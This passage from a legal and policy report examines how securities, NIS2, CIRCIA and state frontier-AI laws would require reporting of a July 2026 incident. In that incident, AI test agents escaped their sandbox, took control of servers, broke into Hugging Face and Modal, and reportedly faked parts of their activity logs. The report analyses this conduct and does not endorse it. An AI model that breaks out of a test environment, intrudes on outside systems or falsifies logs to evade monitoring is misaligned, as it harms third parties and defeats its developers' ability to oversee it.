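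AT&T didn't give the date on which it judged the incident material. A delay is useful only if it is granted before the filing is due, so if the first delay came in time, AT&T can't have made that judgment before 3 May, two weeks after the first report. The government hasn't explained the delays in detail. Records of who calls whom could expose investigators and their informants, which would be a good reason to delay. Because of the delays, customers who might have wanted to change a number or warn a contact had no public filing from AT&T to alert them until July.

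AT&T also wrote that the theft had not had a material impact on its operations and was unlikely to have one on its finances, yet it still filed the disclosure under a heading for material incidents. That isn't necessarily wrong, since an incident can be material for reasons other than money, but AT&T didn't tell investors what those reasons were.

Neither Live Nation nor AT&T named Snowflake in its filing, and Item 1.05 doesn't require the name. The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach* describes the system only as an unnamed third-party cloud database, and AT&T wrote of a third-party cloud platform. A security manager at another Snowflake customer could have read both filings without learning that their own company should check its passwords. Snowflake's public advice of 30 May was far more useful to such a manager, and no securities rule determined when Snowflake issued it.

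### Penalties for vague and misleading statements

A company that describes an incident must not mislead investors about it. The SEC's best-known cases on this point concern the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a software company. Russian government hackers secretly altered its network management program, Orion, and thousands of organisations installed the altered version. On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four of these organisations, all listed or formerly listed companies. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

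| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it knew, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | Intruders had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | An intruder had read a limited number of emails | The intruder had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Intrusions were a risk, in generic terms | Its own network had been affected |
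| Mimecast | $990,000 | An intruder had taken some code and credentials | The type of code taken and the large number of encrypted credentials |

All four cases concerned statements made before Item 1.05 existed, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors. Those rules would still apply if the SEC rescinded Item 1.05. Of the mistakes in these cases, AI developers are most likely to repeat Unisys's, which was to present a past event as a possibility. A listed developer would do the same if its annual report warned that its agents "could" gain access to outside systems when it knew that they already had.

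Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements. They thought the SEC was second-guessing the companies over details that wouldn't have mattered to investors. Their complaint is fair for Mimecast, which had disclosed a good deal, but much weaker for Unisys.

The SEC had also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claim that SolarWinds' first filings about the attack had misled investors. The judge thought that claim relied too much on hindsight. He let the SEC pursue its claim that SolarWinds had described strong password and access controls on its website while staff knew the controls were poor. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, saying the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

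Under the court's ruling, a company is unlikely to be penalized for a hurried filing that turns out to be incomplete if it wrote the filing honestly. The ruling is much less helpful to a company that knows the facts and understates them. It is unclear how often the SEC will now bring such cases, since both commissioners who dissented in 2024 were still in office when it dropped the SolarWinds case.

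### The July 2026 intrusion

OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal were all private companies in July 2026, so none had to file under Item 1.05. JFrog, which makes the Artifactory program, was listed on Nasdaq, but the agents attacked a copy that OpenAI ran on its own servers, and a flaw in a product isn't an incident on the manufacturer's systems.

A listed cloud company that rented servers to Hugging Face or OpenAI would have had an incident on systems it owned, but it would have had to file only if the break-in was important to its own shareholders. For a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, 41 compromised servers at one customer are not important enough. Among listed investors, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in Hugging Face. A fall in the value of those stakes might have belonged in a quarterly report, but owning shares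 in a company doesn't mean the shareholder uses its servers.

Hugging Face's listed customers are the companies most likely to have had to file. Suppose a small listed drug company kept its unpublished model for designing molecules in a private repository, and the agents copied it. The repository is a system the company uses, and the model may account for most of the company's value. The company would probably have had to file within four business days of deciding that the theft was material, even though OpenAI had the copy and was willing to cooperate. But it could only decide this after Hugging Face had told it about the theft, so its filing would have been the last in a series of warnings.

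If OpenAI had been listed, the breach would plainly have fitted the rule's definition of an incident, because its agents had seized one of its own servers and read 956 secrets from its cloud. The money involved was small for a company of its size. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, gives its value as $852 billion in June, and a $100 million clean-up bill would be about 0.01% of that. The case for disclosure is stronger on reputation and regulation. OpenAI sells agents to businesses that have to trust them, and its agents had just broken into another company, so a shareholder would probably have wanted to know.

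The rule would have changed little even if both companies had been listed. OpenAI realised on Monday 20 July that the agents were its own. If it had judged the matter material that day, its filing would have been due on Friday 24 July, three days after its actual public statement. The server compromise that responders found on 5 July would have been hard to call material on what they knew then, because it looked like a technical problem in a research network. If Hugging Face had judged the intrusion material on Monday 13 July, its filing would have been due on Friday 17 July, the day after it published its announcement.

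The definition of an incident has a larger gap, because it covers only events that jeopardise the company's own systems or the information in them. Suppose an agent leaves its test over an internet connection it is allowed to use, finds a leaked password and logs in to the dental booking firm. The developer's systems and data are unharmed. The booking firm has had an incident, but the developer may not have had one under Item 1.05, even if its shareholders would want to know. Any duty to disclose would then come from the developer's regular reports, where it must describe material risks, and from the general rule against misleading investors.

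The rule now applies to Anthropic, which became a reporting company when its SEC registration took effect on 18 November 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, as Anthropic (2026) had expected. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had earlier found several cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. If another came to light today, Anthropic would have to determine whether the model had also endangered Anthropic's own systems, and then whether the episode mattered to investors in a company of its size. Even a break-in that ruined a small business could meet neither condition.

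OpenAI has not gone public yet. It announced in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a share offering, but a confidential draft doesn't bring a duty to file Form 8-Ks, so the company has no four-day deadline for telling the public about another incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has moved the offering to the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors in the meantime. The ban on misleading investors also applies to private share sales, so OpenAI can't give those investors a false account of the July incident.

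### The case for repeal

Banks have led the campaign against Item 1.05. Five trade groups petitioned the SEC to repeal it in May 2025 and asked again on 10 April 2026, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). They argue that investors already get all the information they need under the general rules, through regular reports and voluntary filings under Item 8.01. Their members also report incidents confidentially to banking regulators, and the groups think operational detail belongs in those reports.

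Much of the 2026 letter is about a companion rule, Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. The groups say these descriptions have become nearly identical across companies and may still help attackers, for instance by showing whom to impersonate in a fraudulent email. This criticism of Item 106 is reasonable, but it applies less to Item 1.05, which mainly requires companies to disclose how an incident affects them and lets them omit details that would hamper their response.

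The 2025 petition complained more specifically that criminals use the rule for extortion. In November 2023 a ransomware gang claimed to have reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack, although companies didn't yet have to comply with Item 1.05. The threat is real, but any duty to disclose creates a similar one, and a company can remove it by filing on time.

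If the SEC keeps the rules, the groups want them narrowed, with explicit protection from liability for forward-looking statements, as freewritings.law summarises. They also want the definition of an incident to be closer to the one US banking regulators use, which requires actual harm. That would exclude some cases in which an agent got in but was stopped before it did any damage. The banking rule also requires a bank's service provider to tell the bank as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts its services for four hours or more. That requirement is worth copying, because Item 1.05 does nothing to ensure that providers warn their customers.

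Before the SEC adopted the rule, investors argued that companies were disclosing too little, and inconsistently. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the incident filings. If companies could wait for the next quarterly report, a theft early in the quarter might go undisclosed for months, while insiders and the thieves could trade on it. Confidential reports to a government agency don't reach shareholders, and disclosure under Item 8.01 is voluntary.

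Live Nation's disclosure of a large theft under the voluntary heading is weak support for the banks, because its users' data had been on open sale for four days by then and it gave up little by disclosing the theft. AT&T is the better test, because the public didn't know about the theft of its call records. Its customers might still have received letters under telecommunications rules, but without Item 1.05 AT&T would have had no fixed deadline for telling investors what had happened. On balance the investors have the stronger argument, though the debate has only modest stakes for people harmed by an agent, because the rule was never meant to warn them.

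Item 1.05 remains in force in early December 2026, and the SEC has not yet proposed to repeal or amend it. In January the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, announced that staff would review all of Regulation S-K, the body of disclosure rules that contains Item 106 (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The agency is willing to withdraw disclosure rules. On 29 May it proposed to rescind its climate rules entirely, although they had never taken effect, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Its latest disclosure proposal, published in November, deals with executive pay (SEC, 2026). A new item for AI agents looks improbable, since Atkins refused in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI risks. The banks' letter cites that refusal as a precedent for treating cybersecurity the same way.

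## Critical infrastructure reporting: NIS2 and CIRCIA

A company files with the SEC only after deciding whether an incident is material to its shareholders. Cybersecurity agencies need to hear sooner, while the intruder may still be moving from one company to the next. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires companies in important sectors to warn those agencies within 24 hours. Its US counterpart, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), requires no reports until the government finishes the implementing rule. Both laws cover the theft of code and passwords as well as personal data, so they apply to many agent break-ins that breach notification law does not cover.

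### NIS2 and its thresholds for cloud providers

NIS2 applies to 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. It covers cloud computing providers, data centre operators and managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT), generally those with 50 or more staff. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, so some details vary by country.

Article 23 of NIS2 requires a company to send its national cyber response team or regulator an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must indicate whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of awareness, and a final report within a month of that notification. The authority should respond to the early warning within 24 hours if possible, so a company that reports early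 may get help. HSF Kramer notes that these deadlines apply whether a person or an AI system carried out the attack.

The company must also notify the recipients of its services, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to disrupt those services. If customers face a significant cyber threat, it must tell them what they can do about it. Neither notice has a deadline in hours.

Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 uses numerical thresholds to define a significant incident for cloud providers. Suppose a European company hosts databases for 400,000 users in the EU and has an annual turnover of €40 million. An AI lab's agent escapes from a test, gets into the company's management system and reads the backups of 300 customers. The agent's traffic slows the service for 12,000 users for 50 minutes, and the clean-up costs €180,000.

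| What happened to the provider | Threshold | Invented case | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service completely unavailable | More than 30 minutes | Slow, but never down | No |
| Service limited | More than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for over an hour | 3% of users for 50 minutes | No |
| Data compromised, whatever the cause | More than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller | Under 0.1% of users | No |
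| Data compromised by a suspected malicious action | No minimum | 300 customers' backups | Yes, if the agent's action counts as malicious |
| Direct financial loss | More than €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower | €180,000 | No |

Some other tests apply to every kind of digital provider, such as whether an incident involved a death or the theft of the provider's own trade secrets. The only one that might fit this case covers unauthorised access that could cause severe disruption, and it too requires a suspicion of malice.

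The duty to report therefore depends on whether an agent that broke in to finish a test acted maliciously. If the provider's staff find the intrusion themselves, they will suspect a criminal and should report it. If the AI lab calls first and explains, the provider could argue that it never suspected malice and has nothing to report. That would be perverse, because the lab's honesty would keep the incident from the authorities. The better reading is that deliberately getting past someone's access controls is a malicious action whatever the motive, although the regulation was not drafted for intruders that have no motive.

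Assuming the provider has to report, and that its staff recognised the incident at 11:00 on Tuesday 6 October 2026, the early warning is due by 11:00 on Wednesday and the notification by 11:00 on Friday. The duty to notify recipients of disruption may not cover the 300 customers, because their databases still work. They would then have to rely on the duty to tell customers about threats, on their contracts, or on the GDPR if the backups contain personal data.

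### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

CIRCIA, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires covered entities to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. They must report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack itself was too minor to report. Congress barred CISA from setting an incident deadline shorter than 72 hours, so the US can't copy the EU's 24-hour warning without a new law.

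Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents to cover. The agency published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. It then aimed for May 2026. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, which would run to 30 December.

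Companies don't have to file under CIRCIA until the final rule takes effect, according to CISA's page *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily. The White House received a draft that the public hadn't seen, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it was unclear how far CISA had changed its 2024 proposal. That proposal is therefore an unreliable guide to the rule's content, though it is the best available.

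That text, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that meet a test for their sector, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds. The US recognises 16 of these sectors, and CISA believes that the overwhelming majority of American organisations belong to at least one, so size usually determines whether an organisation is covered. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* puts the number of affected organisations at 316,244.

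An incident would be reportable if it had any of these effects on the covered entity:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business
- unauthorised access to its systems, or to non-public information in them, through a compromise of a cloud provider, managed service provider, data host or other supplier

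The last test has no minimum level of harm. If an agent compromises an insurer's cloud provider and reads one of the insurer's harmless files there, the insurer has to report, even though reading the same file by breaking into the insurer directly would probably not count as a substantial loss. CISA has a reason to want reports of such small incidents, because one file read from each of fifty customers may be the first sign that a shared provider has been compromised.

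The test also depends on whose security failed. In 2025, hackers reached Cloudflare's support records through its supplier Salesloft, so a rule like this would have covered the theft. Cloudflare learned of it on 23 August and would have had to report by 26 August, a week before it told its customers. In the 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers, the thieves used the customers' own passwords and did not breach Snowflake's platform, so those customers would have had to report only if they met one of the other tests.

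In June 2026 CISA held town halls on the proposal. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that participants asked the agency to drop the size test and warned that broad triggers would overwhelm it with low-value reports. Some also worried about storing descriptions of so many companies' defences and unrepaired flaws in one place. CISA made no promises on scope, but it repeatedly asked for objective criteria that it could write into the rule. It also noted that companies can file what they know within 72 hours and send the rest later.

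### Whether the provider or its customer reports

NIS2 places the reporting duty first on the provider, while CIRCIA's supplier test requires customers to report too. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, the financial firm must report a major incident to its regulator, wherever in its supply chain the failure occurred. Its contracts must oblige technology suppliers to assist. The firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. EU regulators also directly supervise the suppliers on which the financial system depends most, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

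The table applies the three laws to an agent that breaks into a cloud provider and reads one customer's confidential files.

| Law | Provider reports to an authority | Customer reports to an authority | Provider must tell the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes, if the incident meets a threshold | Only if NIS2 covers the customer and the incident is significant for its own services | Where appropriate, if the service is likely to suffer |
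| CIRCIA, as proposed | Yes, if covered and its own loss is substantial | Yes, if covered, however little the agent read | No |
| DORA | No, though NIS2 may require it | Yes, if it is a financial firm and the incident is major | As its contract requires |

NIS2 is likely to produce the fastest report, because the provider usually notices the breach first and can report it without waiting for anyone else. Under CIRCIA, the government would have a better idea of who was harmed, since a cloud company may not know that one of its accounts belongs to a water utility. But the customer's 72 hours to report start only when it has reason to believe something happened, and CIRCIA doesn't require the provider to tell the customer. Fein and colleagues therefore advise companies to require prompt notice in their supplier contracts.

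A provider could also file for its customers, because CIRCIA lets a covered entity have a third party submit its report. If an agent compromised a host with fifty covered customers, the host could submit all fifty reports along with its own. Each customer would remain responsible for its report, much as the clinics remain responsible under the GDPR when the booking firm files for them.

Britain never adopted NIS2 and still relies on regulations from 2018, under which cloud providers report serious incidents to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the rules to large data centres and managed service providers and set reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. It would also require these companies and cloud providers to identify the customers an incident is likely to harm and tell them. This duty is clearer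 than the one in NIS2 because it covers harm to the customer and not only disruption of the service. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council described the bill as progressing through Parliament, and it had not become law when HSF Kramer wrote about the Hugging Face intrusion in late July.

### The July 2026 parties

Hugging Face hosts other people's models and runs their code, so it probably counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 for the services it offers in the EU. Someone it believed was an attacker had read its stored data, which meets the threshold for a significant incident that has no minimum. If it became aware of such an incident on Monday 13 July, its early warning to a European cyber agency was due on the 14th, two days before its public announcement, and its fuller notification was due on the 16th. Hugging Face mentioned only a report to law enforcement, but it may also have filed confidentially.

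NIS2 is also simpler than the GDPR for a company like Hugging Face. A cloud provider based outside the EU appoints a representative in one member state where it offers services and answers to that country's authorities rather than to more than two dozen data protection regulators.

Modal rents out computing power, so it would also be a cloud provider if it is large enough and serves EU customers. The NIS2 threshold for compromised data has no condition about whose security failed, so Modal couldn't rely on the customer's mistake as easily as it could under a contract like AWS's. It could argue that the contents of a customer's application aren't data "related to the provision" of its own service. Any deadline would have started only when Modal noticed the incident, and no published account gives that date.

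JFrog had no incident on its own systems to report under either law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more directly relevant to JFrog because it requires makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. That requirement was due to start on 11 September 2026, two months after OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw.

#### Is an AI developer a covered entity?

NIS2 doesn't list AI developers, but OpenAI might still count as a cloud provider. The directive treats software that customers use over the internet as a cloud service, and OpenAI sells access to its models that way. OpenAI could argue that the agents seized a research server unrelated to the service it sells, but the threshold for financial loss weakens that argument. The preamble to the implementing regulation includes legal advice and forensic work in the loss, and OpenAI hired outside lawyers and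 CrowdStrike, so its costs may well have passed the €500,000 threshold.

CIRCIA's proposed rule is less ambiguous. It would cover OpenAI because the company is far too large to be a small business. OpenAI would also meet a second test because it knowingly sells technology services to the federal government, so the rule would still cover it if the size test were dropped, as many companies want. Hugging Face might then not be covered, unless it also has federal customers or sells the kind of privileged software that the proposal lists.

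#### Must an operator report what its agent does to others?

Even if OpenAI is covered, it might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. CIRCIA requires a report from an entity that "experiences" an incident, and each of the proposed tests concerns that entity's own systems, operations or information. Under NIS2, considerable damage to others can make an incident significant, but the incident must still affect the company's own services. If an agent leaves a test by a permitted route and logs in to a third party's server with a leaked password, its operator has nothing to report under CIRCIA and probably nothing under NIS2.

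OpenAI had an incident of its own in July. Its agents had held administrator control of an internal server for nine days. If the proposed rule had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report this to CISA. On 5 July, its responders found signs that someone had taken full control of the server. If those signs gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July.

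The company could have objected that the loss was insubstantial because the server belonged to a research network, but losing a server that handles everyone's software packages is serious. It could also have cited an exclusion for incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, which is meant for hired security testers. That exclusion shouldn't apply, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack targets inside a benchmark, not the server that supplied their software.

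This report might have helped Hugging Face indirectly. CIRCIA reports must describe the attacker's methods and give identifying information about whoever the company reasonably believes is responsible. By 16 July, CISA could have held a report from OpenAI about its own agents and one from Hugging Face about an unidentified agent. Each company had information the other lacked, and CISA could have matched the reports as much as four days before 20 July. CISA says the reporting form it revised in November has the same purpose. Mascellino writes that the form should help the agency connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents.

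Matching the two reports would have depended on someone at CISA reading both promptly and noticing the resemblance. CISA must pass reports to other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, but companies whose systems an agent has entered have no right to a warning by a set time. The Atlantic Council also noted in March that CISA had lost staff and had no confirmed director. Even a report filed on 8 July would probably not have protected Modal's customer, because the agents took over its application the next day and OpenAI couldn't have named it as a target in advance.

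Failing to report would cost a company much less under CIRCIA than under NIS2. Under NIS2, the maximum fine for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under CIRCIA, CISA can ask for the missing information, then issue a subpoena, and then go to court. CIRCIA also bars regulators from using a report as the basis for enforcement against the company that filed it, and exempts the report from freedom of information requests. These protections suit an AI developer that is afraid to admit its agents escaped, but they also prevent the victim from getting the report.

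### Duplicate reports

One incident can require many filings. The 2023 Homeland Security report counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a panel at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, heard that an incident at a single utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes upcoming rules that will give contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving sensitive government information. AI developers that sell to the government may have to follow these rules as well as CIRCIA.

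Congress included an exception for overlapping reports. A company needn't report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar timeframe, provided that the two agencies have an agreement to share it. CISA's proposed rule didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify. An SEC filing would be a poor candidate, because it is due four business days after the company decides the incident is material and can leave out technical details that CISA wants. Reports to state or foreign authorities can't qualify.

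CISA decided against exempting companies that already report to another agency, because it would have had no control over what they reported or when it received the information. That is a good reason for wanting the data, but it doesn't justify making companies submit the same information twice. In September, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements. Fein and colleagues, however, expect any harmonisation to be limited, and note that CISA has not committed to relaxing the "substantially similar" standard.

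In Europe, the portal proposed in the Digital Omnibus would accept reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR. Companies would have fewer forms to file, but the deadlines would still differ. If an agent reached a bank's customer records through the bank's cloud provider, the bank could have four hours after classifying the incident to file its DORA report and 72 hours to file its GDPR report, while the provider could have 24 hours to send its NIS2 warning. The deadlines would also start at different times, because the two companies would not learn of the break-in at the same moment.

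## State laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

NIS2 and CIRCIA mainly cover damage to the reporting company's own systems, so an AI developer whose agent harms somebody else may not have to report it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain dangerous events involving those models, including events that harm outsiders. However, the laws set a high threshold, and a California official told legislators that the July 2026 intrusion did not reach it.

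### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days at full speed to perform that many. A frontier developer is large if its corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the statute provides penalties only for large ones.

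SB 53 places the reporting duty on the company that trained the model, even when someone else runs the agent. If a retailer's agent caused a reportable incident at a supplier, the model's developer, not the retailer, would have to report it. Cloud providers, their tenants and the victims have no duties under the law unless they also train frontier models.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

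1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

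A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

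A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to.

The developer has only 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, if it learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the event must already qualify as a critical safety incident, and the first three kinds all require harm to have happened. Suppose an escaped agent takes control of a hospital's infusion pumps but hasn't yet changed a dose. Unless the agent has also deceived its developer as described in the fourth kind, SB 53 doesn't require the developer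 to notify anyone until a patient is injured.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in 2027, the office must give the Legislature and Governor an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek.

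Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have used the portal in July, though it didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### The July intrusion against the four kinds

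The first kind doesn't fit, because the agents took mostly code, credentials and test material, and there is no sign that they injured anyone. The injury requirement is strange, because even the theft of the complete weights of OpenAI's best model could fall outside the reporting duty if it injured no one. In SB 53's whistleblower protections, the legislature used a wider definition that also covers weight theft causing property damage.

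The incident doesn't qualify as the second kind because the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did meet two of the three conditions in the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. A fall in a listed victim's share price wouldn't have counted toward the damage threshold, because SB 53 excludes losses in share value.

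The third kind best describes what happened in July, since OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. The only reason it doesn't apply is that no one died or was injured.

That leaves the fourth kind, which has three elements. The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the legal research group LawAI in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence is now stronger. The local news site Mission Local, describing the findings published in late August, writes that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. A falsified log interferes with monitoring whatever the agent wanted to achieve, though OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than mislead its staff.

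The next element is the exclusion for evaluations, which is narrower than press accounts have tended to suggest. It appears only in the fourth kind of incident and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider that the exclusion arguably does not apply, which seems the better reading. To use the exclusion, a developer would have to show that it had set out to test whether its agents would deceive it.

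The hardest element to prove is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point to the limited financial harm and the absence of injuries, and consider the intrusion far from an event that kills dozens of people. They add that greater hacking ability can't be enough by itself, because most improvements in AI models make their actions more consequential.

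There is also a reasonable case that the incident qualifies. SB 53 refers to the risk that an incident reveals, and some 700 agents had joined an attack on another company's production servers while their developer didn't know where they were. The same conduct against a hospital network or an electricity company could have been far more dangerous. But SB 53 doesn't specify what the increase in risk should be measured against. The attack seems to qualify if the comparison is with what OpenAI already believed about its models, because OpenAI hadn't foreseen it, but it probably doesn't if the incident has to make mass casualties noticeably more likely.

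At a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had found the answer "far from clear" under all three states' laws. Snow's conclusion was well supported for the first three kinds of reportable incident. But he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so unless the company had briefed the state privately, he lacked the evidence of faked logs, which bears on the fourth kind.

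A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but the statement doesn't explain why an AI model's escape from its developer should be treated like an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the law did cover the intrusion and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had to report it by 4 August. Only a court could decide whether the law covered it, in a penalty case that the Attorney General would have to bring.

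### What California learned without an incident report

SB 53 gives the state two other ways to learn of such events. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OpenAI might have described the July intrusion in one of these summaries, but the office could have received it months later. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

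The fullest count of OpenAI's incidents came from an investigation by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who announced it in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap of more than 50 is large even if many of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, and outsiders can't tell how many were without details.

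Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant and orders to stop the conduct. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had notified affected organisations, published a detailed report and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also said that every major AI lab had encountered the same problem.

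### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final set of amendments in March 2026. The amended law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the remaining differences, several of which concern incident reports.

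| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Clock | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement or public safety agency, with the 72-hour report still due |
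| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to add reporting requirements by regulation | None | Yes |

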